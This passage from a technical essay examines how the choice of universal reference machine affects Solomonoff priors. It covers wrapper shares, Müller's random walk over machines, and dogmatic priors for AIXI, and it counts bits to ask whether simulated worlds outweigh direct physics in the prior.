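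The share can vary this much without affecting a single prediction. The comments under *A Technical Introduction* contain a dispute about a similar case. Suppose that a hypothesis ν is an equal mixture of hypotheses ν0 and ν1. Giving weight 1/3 to each of the three leads to the same predictions as ignoring ν and giving weight 1/2 to each of ν0 and ν1. A commenter asked why it should matter how we write down the same beliefs. The post's author first called the difference practical, but then withdrew the word. A further comment pointed out that some proposed agent designs use the weights of hypotheses directly, and for those designs the division could matter. The predictions alone give us no reason to prefer either V or V′ over the other.

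W is easy to confuse with the "universality probability", which interested the statistician Chris Wallace. This is the probability that a universal machine stays universal after every bit of an endless random input. Barmpalias and Dowe prove that it lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every universal machine, although Wallace had guessed that it was zero. It is the same for U and V, since V stays universal until it reaches U, which it does with probability 1. W is stricter because it requires the machine to return to exactly its own behaviour, so it can differ between U and V.

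### Shares that cannot vanish

We have no formula like W × m(x) for simulated worlds and agents, because we have no exact rule for classifying the programs. We can still prove something about any rule that satisfies certain conditions.

Let D be the set of programs that the rule calls direct, and let m_D(x) be the total weight of the programs in D that print x. Suppose that an algorithm can list the members of D. Suppose also that U remains universal when we allow it to run only the programs in D. The restricted U is then a universal machine in its own right, and the invariance theorem gives a constant c, the same for every x, such that

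m_D(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × m(x).

If c is 10, direct programs hold at least 0.1% of the weight of every string, however long or complicated, so the embedded share can't approach 100% as strings grow. If the embedded programs satisfy the same two conditions, the direct share can't approach 100% either.

We can often check the conditions for embedded programs by finding a suitable opening string. For example, let g be a string that makes U compute the Game of Life from a starting pattern containing a universal computer, load the rest of the input onto that computer as a program for U, and print the result. Then gp prints whatever p prints, for every p. At least 2^(−|g|) of the weight of every string consists of programs that compute a world and read the answer out of it. If g takes 500 bits, this is about 3 × 10^(−151). It is a tiny share, but it never shrinks. (Since g is also a wrapper, these programs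 are already part of W.)

For a set that an algorithm can list, the direct share stays above some fixed positive level if and only if m_D is a universal probability. In the definition Tadaki uses, a distribution m* that an algorithm can approximate from below is a universal probability if, for every other such distribution r, there is a constant C with r(x) ≤ C × m*(x) for all x. If m_D is a universal probability, applying the definition with r = m gives the bound. Conversely, if m_D is never less than a fixed positive fraction of m, it inherits the property from m.

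Another, simpler test doesn't require an algorithm that lists D. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) restates Levin's result that the universal mixture, the output probabilities of the reference machine and 2^(−K(x)) all agree up to constant factors. So D passes if, for every x, it contains a program for x at most d bits longer than the shortest, with the same d for all x. The programs with no wrapper pass with d = 0, because they always include the shortest program. No algorithm can recognise every wrapper, so we may be unable to list these programs, but their share is exactly 1 − W.

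Mark Xu's invented language python^10, in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, suggests how the universality condition can fail. Suppose the first bit of U's input selects one of two modes. If the bit is 0, U runs the rest of the input on an ordinary universal machine D₀. If it is 1, the rest must be a program for D₀ in which each bit appears ten times in a row. Call programs that begin with 1 direct and those that begin with 0 embedded, since the latter go through an interpreter for D₀.

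The direct programs can print anything that D₀ can. But an n-bit program for D₀ becomes 10n bits long when repeated, so the number of extra bits needed to avoid the interpreter grows with the program's length. If the shortest D₀-program for x has 100 bits, the direct programs hold at most 2^(−900) of the weight of x. As strings get more complicated, the direct share shrinks further and the embedded share tends to 1. To keep their share from vanishing, direct programs must be able to compute everything with only a fixed number of extra bits.

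A time limit causes the same failure. Suppose we call a program direct if it prints its n-bit output within 2^n steps. An algorithm can list these programs. Given n, a program can also run every possible input for 2^n steps. This task is finite because no run can read more than 2^n bits in that time. The program then adds up the weight that goes to each n-bit string and prints the string x_n that received the least.

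There are 2^n strings to share a total weight of at most 1, so the direct programs for x_n weigh at most 2^(−n). The program that finds x_n only needs to contain n and a fixed set of instructions, which takes about 2 log2 n bits plus a constant c. So m(x_n) is at least about 2^(−c)/n², and the direct share is at most about

2^c × n² / 2^n,

which tends to 0. At n = 100 it is already below 2^c × 10^(−26). The program that finds x_n does so by running all the fast programs inside itself, so we could reasonably call it embedded.

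The conditions are also doubtful for simulated worlds. The shortest program for a text that people write in a simple universe may compute the whole universe and copy the text out, and any program that doesn't compute a universe may be far longer. If there is no limit to how much longer, the direct share has no fixed lower bound. The bound on embedded programs is safer, because an opening string like g is enough to prove it.

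We also cannot expect a general method for checking universality. Barmpalias and Dowe report that recognising universal prefix-free machines is complete for the class Σ₃, so no algorithm can do it, even one with access to the answer to every halting question. We therefore have to prove universality separately for each definition of "direct".

Even where the bounds hold, the direct share can be very small. On machine V with k = 20, it is the same positive number for every string, so it never tends to zero, but it is less than a millionth. Bounds of this kind constrain trends over infinitely many strings, so we can't use them to determine whether embedded programs hold most of the weight of one particular string, such as the record of our observations.

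### Programs close to the shortest

The simpler test above looks for a direct program only slightly longer than the shortest, so the number of candidates matters. Chaitin (2003) says in *From Philosophy to Program Size* that any x has at most about 2^c programs within c bits of its shortest. He adds that we can easily obtain any of these programs from any other. He therefore calls the shortest and nearly shortest programs for x "essentially unique".

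The limit of about 2^c follows from the coding theorem, as we saw earlier, but *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also sketches an argument that doesn't use weights. There are at most 2^(L+1) programs of up to L bits, so at most 2^(L−r+1) strings can have 2^r programs each. If x is one of these strings, we can describe it by its position in a list of them. K(x), the length of the shortest program for x, is therefore at most about L − r, plus a term of order log L because the description must also specify L and r.

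"Essentially unique" could mislead here. A string may have about a million programs within 20 bits of the shortest, and these can work differently. One might compute our physics directly while another simulates a different universe containing a simulation of ours. Chaitin's point that one can be obtained from another is about information, not about how the programs work. Given one, we can run it to get x, search for other short programs that print x, and pick out the one we want by its position in the resulting list. This requires few extra bits, though the search may take an enormous amount of time.

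Tadaki gives a sharper count. Let K(n, x) be the length of the shortest program that prints both the number n and the string x. On any prefix-free machine, the number of programs for x with at most n bits is no more than a constant times

2^(n − K(n, x)).

He also constructs an optimal machine that reaches this limit up to a constant factor. Each of its programs starts with a section that specifies the program's total length n and its output x. The machine reads n bits in total, ignores everything after the opening section, and prints x. If the opening section has K(n, x) bits, the remaining n − K(n, x) bits can be anything.

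Tadaki's estimates imply that x has at least about 2^j/j² programs on this machine that are j bits longer than K(x), again up to a constant factor. So the exponential growth mentioned in the forum thread can occur, and at nearly the fastest possible rate. A single program 1,000 bits longer than the shortest has only 2^(−1000) of the shortest program's weight, but all the programs of that length together can have about a millionth of it. The factor of 1/j² keeps the sum over all lengths finite.

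But the extra programs on Tadaki's machine differ only in their padding, which the machine never runs. So a string can have very many long programs without any of them containing a simulation.

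## Choosing the reference machine

Nobody would pick V or V′ as a reference machine except to make a point, because V throws away most of its input and V′ usually prints nothing. If we had a precise definition of a natural machine, and only one machine met it, we could calculate W for that machine and so find the share of the prior that passes through wrappers. Müller looked for such a definition in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010).

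### Machines with an answer built in

Müller starts with a string s of a million coin tosses. On a machine with a simple design, which he calls U_nice, s almost certainly has no short program, so its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). He then builds a machine U_bad that has s stored inside it:

U_bad(0) = s

U_bad(1y) = U_nice(y).

U_bad prints s after reading a single 0. After a 1, it behaves like U_nice, so it is universal. The probability of s on this machine is more than 1/2.

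Müller doesn't discuss simulated worlds here, but we can use his trick to make the claim about them true or false by our choice of machine. Let x be the record of our observations, and let p be a program that prints x by computing a simpler universe in which somebody simulates ours. We build a machine that runs p after reading a 0 and behaves like U after reading a 1. The one-bit program 0 then has weight 1/2, and all the other programs for x together have weight m(x)/2, which is tiny. So nearly all the weight of x comes from a simulated world. If we build the laws of physics and the location of a camera into the machine instead of p, nearly all the weight comes from a direct program.

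U_bad also has almost no wrappers, because storing a random string in a machine makes it very hard to emulate, even on the same machine. If w is a wrapper for U_bad, then U_bad(w0) = U_bad(0) = s. U_bad prints nothing on longer inputs that begin with 0, so w must have the form 1z, and U_nice must print s on input z0. Each wrapper 1z therefore corresponds to a U_nice program z0 that has the same length and prints s. All such programs together weigh about 2^(−1,000,000), so W for U_bad is at most about that.

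### A random walk between machines

Müller considers a machine unnatural if it is hard to emulate. U_bad needs one extra bit to emulate U_nice, but U_nice needs about a million extra bits to emulate U_bad, because the program has to contain s.

To turn this into a probability for each machine, he defines a random walk. Suppose the walk is at a universal machine C, which behaves like D after reading a 0 and like E after reading a 1. If D and E are both universal, the walk moves to each with probability 1/2. If only one is universal, the walk moves to that one with probability 1.

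Such a walk might settle down, so that in the long run it spends a fixed proportion of its time at each machine. Müller looks for a stationary distribution μ, which is a set of proportions that one more step leaves unchanged:

μ(D) = Σ μ(C) × P(C → D), taken over all universal machines C.

P(C → D) is the probability that a walk at C moves to D. If μ existed, we could average the probability of a string over all machines, weighting each machine C by μ(C), and we would not have to choose a reference machine. We could average W in the same way.

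A simplified case with only U_nice and U_bad shows why this might work. The walk leaves U_bad for U_nice immediately and goes back with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). The proportions stay constant only if equal amounts of probability flow in each direction, so μ(U_bad) is about 2^(−1,000,000) times μ(U_nice).

The probability that the walk returns to its starting machine resembles W, since both concern inputs that make a machine emulate itself. It is never smaller than W, but it can be much larger because the walk avoids every branch in which the machine stops being universal. For example, V′ runs U if its input begins with k ones and otherwise prints nothing, so W for V′ is at most 2^(−k). The walk must supply the k ones, which take it to U, so its chance of returning to V′ is its chance of reaching V′ from U. A description of V′ needs only k and some fixed instructions, which take about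 2 log2 k bits plus a constant, so this chance is at least a constant divided by k². For k = 1,000, W is below 10^(−301), while the chance of returning is at least a millionth of the constant.

### The walk that may never come back

Müller proves that the walk over all universal machines has no stationary distribution. He drops the prefix-free requirement for this proof, so a machine may print different outputs for an input and for a longer input that begins with it.

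The proof uses a machine M1, which cuts its input into blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on, leaving any spare bits at the end. If some block contains only zeros, M1 runs a fixed universal machine U on everything after the first such block. Otherwise, M1 prints a one for each complete block.

If the first bit is 0, M1 becomes U. If it is 1, M1 becomes M2, a machine that reads a block of two bits next. In general, M_i reads a block of i bits. It becomes U if they are all zeros and M_(i+1) otherwise. Only one of the 2^i possible blocks is all zeros, so M_i becomes M_(i+1) with probability 1 − 2^(−i).

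| i | Chance of moving from M_i to M_(i+1) | Chance that a walk from M1 gets to M_(i+1) along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 2 | 3/4 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 7/8 | 32.8% |
| 4 | 15/16 | 30.8% |
| 10 | 1023/1024 | 28.9% |

All the machines in the chain are universal, because i zeros turn M_i into U. They are also all different, because M_i prints i − 1 ones when its input is empty. The product 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … doesn't shrink to zero but converges to about 0.289. So a walk that starts at M1 has roughly a 29% chance of following the chain forever and never returning. (Müller checks that the machines halfway through a block also differ from M1.)

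This rules out a stationary distribution. The walk can get from any universal machine to any other, and by a standard theorem, such a walk can have a stationary distribution only if it is certain to return to where it started. As the number of steps grows, the probability of finding the walk at any particular machine tends to zero.

Müller compares M1 to a computer virus because each machine in the chain emulates many slightly modified copies of itself. An input can take M1 through a thousand layers of these modified copies without contributing anything to W, because a wrapper has to restore the original behaviour exactly.

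### Smaller sets of machines

Some smaller sets of universal machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set responds to the same reset word u, a fixed string of at least two bits. Whenever u appears in the input, the machine discards everything up to that point and runs a fixed universal machine on what follows. Wherever the walk is, the next |u| bits are u with probability at least 2^(−|u|), which takes the walk to a particular machine, R. The walk therefore keeps returning to R, and μ(R) is at least 2^(−|u|).

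Nearly every long input to R passes through a wrapper. To see this from the definition, let the reset word u be 001. Then R(w001y) = R(y) for all strings w and y, so w001 is always a wrapper. Only inputs that never contain 001 can avoid wrappers of this kind, and they make up 2.7% of 20-bit inputs and about a billionth of 100-bit inputs.

Something similar must happen in any set that has a stationary distribution, because the walk is then certain to return to every machine in the set. If we chose our reference machine by Müller's method, we would be selecting machines to which the walk keeps returning. A high share of wrappers would then be a result of how we chose the machine, and would give us no information about the prior. The effect is weaker on prefix-free machines, for which W is always less than 1, because their programs end while the walk continues forever.

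Even within such a set, emulation lengths only loosely constrain the probabilities. Müller shows that if C needs a bits to emulate D, and D needs b bits to emulate C, then μ(D)/μ(C) lies between 2^(−a) and 2^b. For U_nice and U_bad, this would guarantee only that U_bad is at most twice as probable as U_nice.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller argues from a symmetry that no one set of machines is more natural than all the others. Let σ be a computable, reversible renaming of strings, such as swapping 0s and 1s. For any machine C, let σC be the machine that runs C and then renames its output. If C emulates D through some string, then σC emulates σD through the same string. So renaming the outputs of all the machines changes none of the walk's probabilities.

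So if a set with a stationary distribution contains the renamed versions of all its members, each machine has the same probability as its renamed versions. The set of all universal machines contains infinitely many renamed versions of each machine. Their equal probabilities must all be zero, since otherwise the sum would exceed 1. Every machine would then have probability zero, and the probabilities could not sum to 1. This is a second proof that the full set has no stationary distribution. The same reasoning applies to the set of universal prefix-free machines.

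The symmetry also means that no smaller set can be the only candidate. If a set has a stationary distribution, renaming the outputs of all its machines gives a set that also has one, with the strings' probabilities rearranged to match.

These are theorems about one particular random walk. Müller draws a much broader conclusion, that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail. He argues that a string usually stands for something, and we choose how to encode it. For example, we could describe a box of gas by listing the positions of its particles first, or their velocities first. The two strings differ by a computable renaming, and they may have different complexities although the gas is the same.

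Müller presents this as his own interpretation. People can still agree on a code and a machine by convention. A simple renaming also has a limited effect. If a program of d bits can carry out the renaming and another of d bits can undo it, the complexity of any string changes by at most about d bits, though we have to measure d on some machine.

Renaming outputs does not change the share that passes through wrappers. σ(U(wy)) equals σ(U(y)) exactly when U(wy) equals U(y), so U and σU have the same wrappers and the same W. V and V′ have different values of W because they treat their input differently, so agreeing on a code for the outputs would not remove that difference. The code does matter for simulated worlds, because it determines which string is the record of our observations.

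### Averaging over machines

Participants in the forum discussion *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* arrive at similar ideas. One imagines a space of programming languages in which the distance between two languages is the length of an interpreter. Another compares this to finding a stationary distribution but can't tell whether one exists. Müller's theorem shows that none exists if the space contains every universal machine. A third participant suggests averaging each hypothesis's prior over all universal machines, and someone replies that this requires first choosing a distribution over the machines.

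*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that averaging the priors of all universal machines, each with a positive weight, gives just another universal prior. This is because the weights multiply. If a machine has weight 1/4 and gives a hypothesis weight 1/8, it contributes 1/32 to that hypothesis's weight in the average.

Less obviously, every universal prior ξ is an average of this kind. Let c be any average over all the machines. Since ξ is a mixture of all the hypotheses that an algorithm can approximate from below, it already contains c with some positive weight. Take away a small part δ of that weight and rescale what remains, and call the result ξ′. Then

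ξ = (1 − δ) × ξ′ + δ × c.

ξ′ is itself a universal prior, and c spreads the remaining δ over all the others. If δ is 1/1000, at least 99.9% of the weight falls on the single prior ξ′. So by choosing the weights we can obtain any universal prior at all, and averaging has only moved the arbitrary choice from the machine to the weights. By the representation theorem in Sterkenburg, those two choices were equivalent to begin with.

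Young's purpose is to model learning from a collection of sequences, which shifts weight towards the machines that made those sequences probable. Young notes that no universal machine's weight ever falls to zero, so no amount of data would leave only one machine. A worse problem for our question is that V and U give every string the same probability, so no data can change their relative weights, even if W is tiny for U and close to 1 for V.

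Even the fair coin is a choice. *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) shows that we can get the same class of priors by feeding suitable universal monotone machines bits from any computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. With a coin that lands on 1 in 90% of tosses, for example, a wrapper made of ten ones would contribute about 0.35 to the share instead of 0.001.

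### Machines that ruin an agent

A badly chosen machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that agents have no such guarantee. They study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that chooses actions to maximise expected reward under a universal prior over environments.

Take any computable policy π, however foolish, and let ξ be a universal prior over environments, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, it receives a reward of 0 forever. Their "dogmatic prior" is

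ξ′ = (1/2) × ν + (ε/2) × ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Some universal machine has ξ′ as its prior.

Suppose ε is 0.01. While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so the probability of ν stays at 1/1.01, or about 99%. If the agent departs from π, its expected reward is at most 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01. It therefore continues with π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. AIXI would follow it indefinitely and do worse than random guessing.

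They also build an "indifference prior" for an agent that lives for m steps. The machine combines the agent's first m actions with m random bits of the program, so that every action looks equally good.

The agent cannot learn that the dogmatic prior is wrong, because it never does anything that would distinguish ν from ξ. Similarly, if the reference machine gives an advantage to a simulated world that reproduces our records exactly, those records can never reduce that advantage.

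### Short descriptions and simple hardware

We could try to exclude such machines by requiring a simple design. Hutter and Rathmanner (2011, quoted on the quotation site Quotables, 2018) wrote that hard-coding a long arbitrary number into a computer is clearly not natural. They assume that the reference machine has no such bias, but concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition.

A more exact version requires short compilers in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this only transfers the choice to the standard machine. Their bad machines may also satisfy the requirement. A compiler for the dogmatic machine needs little more than descriptions of U, the policy π and ε, and the description of π is very short if the policy is to do nothing. In the other direction, the dogmatic machine can run U with −log2 ε extra bits, rounded up,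 which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. A participant in *Open Problems* adds that there are infinitely many groups of languages whose members have short interpreters for one another, so choosing a group is as arbitrary as choosing a language.

Knowing that a wrapper has a short description tells us very little about its W. We can describe either V or V′ by adding just a simple rule about blocks to a description of U, yet V has a high W and V′ has a low one.

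Choosing a machine that is simple to build in our physics doesn't help with wrappers either, because V and V′ need only a small counter in front of U's circuits. It also doesn't clearly favour direct programs over simulated worlds, since a machine can be easy to build and still need a long program to compute our physics. If the machine's basic operations were our laws of physics, the laws would add almost nothing to the length of the intended generator. But, as in Wei Dai's comparison, they would add just as little to a program for a universe with the same laws in which somebody simulates ours.

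The 2018 forum post *Is the Human Brain a Valid Choice for the Universal Turing Machine in Solomonoff Induction?* objects to using physics at all. The prior is supposed to represent what we believe before seeing any data, so our knowledge of atoms shouldn't influence the choice of machine. The post then proposes a machine that consists of a simulated person in an empty room with an endless notebook. The input is instructions in English, and the output encodes sensory data. On this machine, a reasoner writes every string. If we counted every program that contains a reasoner as embedded, the choice of machine alone would make the embedded share 100%.

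*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) shows that a stricter definition of universality does not narrow the options for ordinary prefix complexity. Given any optimal prefix-free machine, the proof takes a program that is not the shortest for its output and uses that string, followed by zeros, as a prefix for the programs of a universal machine. Enough zeros are added that no new program is short enough to lower any string's complexity. The new machine is universal in the stricter sense and assigns every string the same complexity as before. The old machine may have had no wrappers, but the new one must have some. Requiring the stricter kind of universality therefore guarantees that W is positive but gives no further information about its size.

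*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone adopt a "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Anyone who prefers another language can keep an interpreter for it in a store of background information that the machine consults. This keeps the constants in the paper's theorems small. But a program in such a language would always run through an interpreter, so it would count as embedded on a broad definition of embedding.

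A stricter approach is to disregard any result that depends on the machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a theory based on algorithmic probability and counts a result as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. By this standard, the theory makes no prediction about which programs hold most of the weight of our observations, because we can always build a machine with the opposite answer built in.

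If we accept only machines with short compilers for one another, claims about simulated worlds can still hold for all of them. Suppose the compilers between two machines are at most c bits long in each direction, and compiling a program doesn't change whether we call it embedded. Switching machines then changes the total weight of the embedded programs by a factor of at most 2^c, and the same is true of the direct programs, so the ratio between the two totals changes by a factor of at most 2^(2c). With 20-bit compilers, that factor is 2^40, or about a trillion. If one kind of program outweighs the other by more than that on one machine, it also outweighs it on the other machine.

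Twenty bits is probably far too optimistic. Bauwens and colleagues quote Andrey Kolmogorov, who doubted that anyone could choose a machine without being arbitrary. He expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits, but not by tens of thousands, and considered this good enough for measuring the complexity of *War and Peace*. One participant in *Open Problems* would trust a simple-looking machine only to within a few thousand bits. If the compilers take 300 bits each, simulated worlds would need to lead direct programs by more than 600 bits before we could be sure that the choice of machine had not produced the lead.

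## Counting the bits for our universe run inside a simpler one

To find out whether the universal prior gives more weight to simulated worlds, and how much more, we can compare two ways of printing x, the record of our observations. The direct route computes our own physics, P, and reads x off our universe. The nested route computes a simpler physics, P′, and reads x off a simulation of our universe that someone there is running. P and P′ include the starting conditions and take |P| and |P′| bits to describe.

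Each program also needs a pointer to x in the world it computes, and we count any instructions for decoding x as part of the pointer. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, credits Marcus Hutter with the rule that we should add the pointer's length to that of the physics and minimise the sum. Hutter had in mind theories that compute a vast number of universes. Such a theory can be very short, but we can't use it to predict anything until we specify which observer in which universe we are, and that may take many bits.

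Suppose that coin tosses supply everything after the description of P, and let g be the probability that they form a pointer to x. The direct programs of this form then have total weight 2^(−|P|) × g. Let f be the probability that coin tosses after the description of P′ form a pointer to x in a simulation. The nested programs then weigh 2^(−|P′|) × f. Dividing one total by the other and taking logarithms gives

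lead of the nested route = (|P| − |P′|) + log2(f/g).

No published source gives this formula, but it follows from the definitions. With a lead of 10 bits, the nested programs have about a thousand times as much weight as the direct ones. If the lead is negative, the direct programs have more weight.

Counting only two-part programs changes the totals by at most a constant factor. Leuenberger shows this by having one random program print a list and another print a number *n*, then taking the *n*th item on the list. The probability that this item is *a* equals *m*(*a*) up to a constant factor. As with the coding theorem, the constant could be large enough to hide a lead of a few dozen bits.

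Random events in our physics need not affect the comparison. Schmidhuber points out that the laws of quantum mechanics don't determine how each measurement turns out, so a program that prints our history must also contain that information. On the direct route, it comes from the program's remaining bits, while on the nested route, the pointer must pick out a simulation in which every event turned out as it did here. If the simulators sample histories with the right probabilities, this reduces f and g by the same factor.

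### The bit counts from the forum thread

The participant who supplied the bit counts listed three assumptions that would favour simulation. The first is that some universes have physics that is, say, 20 bits simpler than ours, and that intelligent beings there control at least about a millionth of the matter or space. The second is that these beings use at least about a millionth of their matter or space to simulate us. The third is that they have a better way of arriving at our physics than trying every possibility.

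We can set the third assumption aside for now. Suppose the simulators run our entire universe, so that a pointer that has reached the simulation must still locate us inside it, just as it would in the real universe. Then f/g is the probability that the pointer reaches the simulation. If the pointer lands at random, it must hit the millionth of space that the beings control, and within that the millionth that they use for us, so f/g is 10^(−12). Each factor of a millionth adds about 20 bits to the nested programs, so their lead is about 20 − 40 = −20 bits. The direct programs therefore outweigh the nested ones by about a million to one.

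The participant may instead have meant that the simulations fill a millionth of the whole universe. In that case, the count includes only one factor of a millionth, and the two routes take about the same number of bits. The same is true if restricting a pointer to matter that intelligent beings control takes almost no extra bits. The participant gave 20 bits only as an example and was unsure which way the argument goes, so other numbers are worth trying.

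| Physics simpler by | Share of space the beings control | Part of that share spent on us | Lead of the nested route | Nested to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1/2 | 1/1,000 | −11 bits | 1 to 2,000 |
| 20 bits | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | −20 bits | 1 to 950,000 |
| 20 bits | all of it | 1/1,000,000 | 0 bits | about even |
| 20 bits | 1/2 | 1/1,000 | +9 bits | 520 to 1 |
| 40 bits | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 0 bits | about even |
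| 100 bits | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | +60 bits | 10^18 to 1 |

The beings in the second row could gain at most 40 bits by conquering their whole universe and simulating nothing but ours. A universe whose physics is 100 bits simpler gains far more than that with no extra effort by its inhabitants. The difference in physics is therefore the most important number in the table, and the one we know least about, because nobody knows the shortest description of our own physics.

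Each row also considers only one simpler universe. Every universe whose inhabitants simulate ours adds to the nested side, so a million universes like the one in the second row would make the two sides equal. If |P′| is 480 bits, there are 2^480 strings of that length, far more than a million, but we can't tell how many of them describe a universe with a civilisation in it, let alone one that simulates ours.

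### Simulators who try everything

We now turn to the third assumption. Suppose the simulators run every possible program and give each program of n bits a share 2^(−n) of their computing time. Our physics then gets a share of 2^(−|P|). Even if the simulators use all the matter in their universe, the lead is only

(|P| − |P′|) − |P| = −|P′|.

So the nested route is longer than P by the full length of P′. As with any program that runs every other program, picking out our universe within P′ takes as many bits as writing out P, so describing P′ saves no bits.

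Suppose that P takes 500 bits and P′ takes 480. The nested route then carries more weight only if the simulators devote more than 2^(−20) of their effort to our physics. To do this, they would have to narrow the 2^500 possible 500-bit strings down to the equivalent of about a million equally likely candidates. The participant found this fairly plausible because devising laws of physics seems much easier for an intelligent being.

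In Schmidhuber's 1997 paper, a "Great Programmer" runs all computable universes on a "Big Computer". Some of these universes contain another Great Programmer who does the same, and so on in infinite chains. Schmidhuber adds that one of us could be a Great Programmer if our universe allowed enough storage and time, and computing without faults.

He doesn't say how much of the prior belongs to each level of the chain. His Big Computer spends every second step on the first program in an alphabetical list, every second remaining step on the second program, and so on, so the kth program gets 2^(−k) of the steps. On a binary list, a 500-bit program comes at around position 2^500, and a pointer to a random step would have almost no chance of landing on it. But a pointer that names the program takes about 500 bits. The weight of a simulated universe therefore depends on how we point to it, even when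 we know exactly what the computer does.

An infinite chain can also have very little weight. If each further level adds 20 bits to the description, all the nested levels together weigh about a millionth as much as the direct program. A chain in which every universe is simpler than the one it simulates must end, because no description can be shorter than zero bits.

A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, restates the 1997 prediction as the claim that the most probable universe is the simplest one compatible with our existence. This could support either route, because a simpler universe in which somebody simulates ours is arguably compatible with our existence too.

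### A trillion copies

In January 2025 Cole Wyeth, who researches the theory of AIXI, wrote in *responses to all criticisms of aixi* that a hypothesis in which somebody simulates us looks like "a pure complexity penalty" over ordinary physics, unless the simulation helps explain something we observe. He also complained that people make claims of this kind about the universal prior without proving any theorems.

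Wei Dai compared the lengths in a reply to this post. He gives both universes the same laws, so the simulators gain nothing from simpler physics. Their advantage is that they colonise their universe and build a trillion full-scale physical copies of our world. Wei Dai argues that each copy has about the same weight as the original, so together they far outweigh it. He accepts that some civilisations will never build simulations, but thinks the number of copies more than makes up for this.

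The usual objection is that we have to say which copy we mean. If we number the copies from one to a trillion, a typical number takes about 40 bits to write down. Each copy then has about 2^(−40) of the weight of the program that leads to the list, so the trillion copies together have about the same weight as that program. Some numbers, such as one or a billion, have shorter descriptions, but by the Kraft inequality, the weights of all the numbers can't add up to more than 1 under any system of numbering. In the comments on Wyeth's second post, *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one participant writes that running a trillion simulations certainly doesn't increase the weight by a factor of a trillion compared with running one.

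Yet Wei Dai's conclusion does follow if pointers are coordinates. The Earth takes up about 3 × 10^(−60) of the volume of the observable universe, so a random pointer lands on it with probability of about 2^(−198). Each reconstructed Earth in a universe of the same size has the same probability. If there are a trillion of them, a random pointer is a trillion times as likely to land on one, which gives the nested route an advantage of about 40 bits.

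Suppose instead that a short description that picks out our planet, such as "the first planet where somebody builds a computer", takes 30 bits to write as a program. (The real figure could be quite different.) If finding the simulators' list of reconstructed planets also takes 30 bits, then finding each copy takes 70 bits: 30 for the list and 40 for the copy's position in it. All the copies together then weigh 2^(−30), the same as the original.

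Wei Dai's argument depends on a pointer to each copy being about as short as a pointer to the original. This holds in the example with coordinates but not in the one with descriptions. The universal prior allows both kinds of pointer and adds up their weights, so the shorter kind counts for more. The trillion copies have a combined weight of 2^(−158) through coordinates but 2^(−30) through the description. If any reasonably short description picks out our planet, the factor of a trillion disappears.

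Because f can't exceed 1, the nested route can lead by at most log2(1/g) bits when both universes have equally simple physics. This limit is roughly the length of the shortest pointer to x in our own universe. The simulators can get closer to it by making more copies.

### What the simulators save on the pointer

Wyeth rejects the factor of a trillion but grants that the simulators have a different advantage. A direct program needs bits to specify a planet with observers on it, because the prior also allows for observations from inside a star or a cloud of dust. Simulators who care just about decision makers would simulate only inhabited planets, so a pointer into their simulations can omit most of the bits needed to specify our planet.

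In the second row of the table, the simulators ran our whole universe, and the nested route needed 20 more bits than the direct program. If they run only the Earth and its immediate surroundings, and the direct program has to locate the Earth by coordinates, the nested route saves 198 bits and needs 178 fewer than the direct program. If the direct program can use a 30-bit description instead, the nested route saves at most 30 bits and needs at most 10 fewer.

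Wyeth reduces the question to whether the simulators' physics is more complicated than a pointer to our planet. We can recover this from the formula for the lead. Suppose the simulators try every physics, as before, but show only places like ours, so that f is about 2^(−|P|). If the pointer in the direct program takes ℓ bits, then g is 2^(−ℓ), and the lead is

(|P| − |P′|) − |P| + ℓ = ℓ − |P′|.

If P′ takes 480 bits, even saving 198 bits on coordinates is not enough for the nested route to win. P′ would have to take fewer than 198 bits. Simulators who are better than chance at finding our physics would need a smaller saving.

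Wyeth then argues that ℓ can't be much larger than |P′|. If intelligent life fills the simulators' universe, a program can obtain a description of intelligence by computing that universe. A program for our physics could do the same, then search our universe for something intelligent. Finding our planet this way would take roughly |P′| bits, plus the bits needed to specify the search. On this argument the simulators have no large advantage, although Wyeth doesn't claim to know whether ℓ or |P′| is greater. He concludes that the argument for simulation isn't obviously flawed.

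The researcher Abram Demski noticed that locating the simulators in time may take extra bits. Specifying a random step among the first 2^n steps of a universe takes about n bits. If civilisations in P′ run their simulations at a step number a million times larger than that of our observations in P, the pointer on the nested route needs 20 more bits, which would cancel the 20 bits saved on physics. A program could avoid these extra bits by waiting for the first intelligent beings to appear. But if it has to contain a definition of intelligence, the same definition would also be enough to locate us in our own universe without any simulators.

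*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) suggests that running even a single copy of a simulation may make no difference to whether someone wakes up in it. It considers a patient who asks whether they will wake up in a simulation that a company has built for them. It tentatively answers that they might, but that the simulated world exists mathematically whatever the company does. The patient is unlikely to wake up in a complicated paradise made to suit them, because such a world isn't algorithmically simple.

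Under the universal prior, however, the company can increase the paradise's weight by building it. A program can then compute our physics and read the paradise off the company's computer, which may take far fewer bits than describing the paradise from scratch. A world that looks complicated can therefore have a short description because someone in a simple world built it.

### Reading a mind out of a computer

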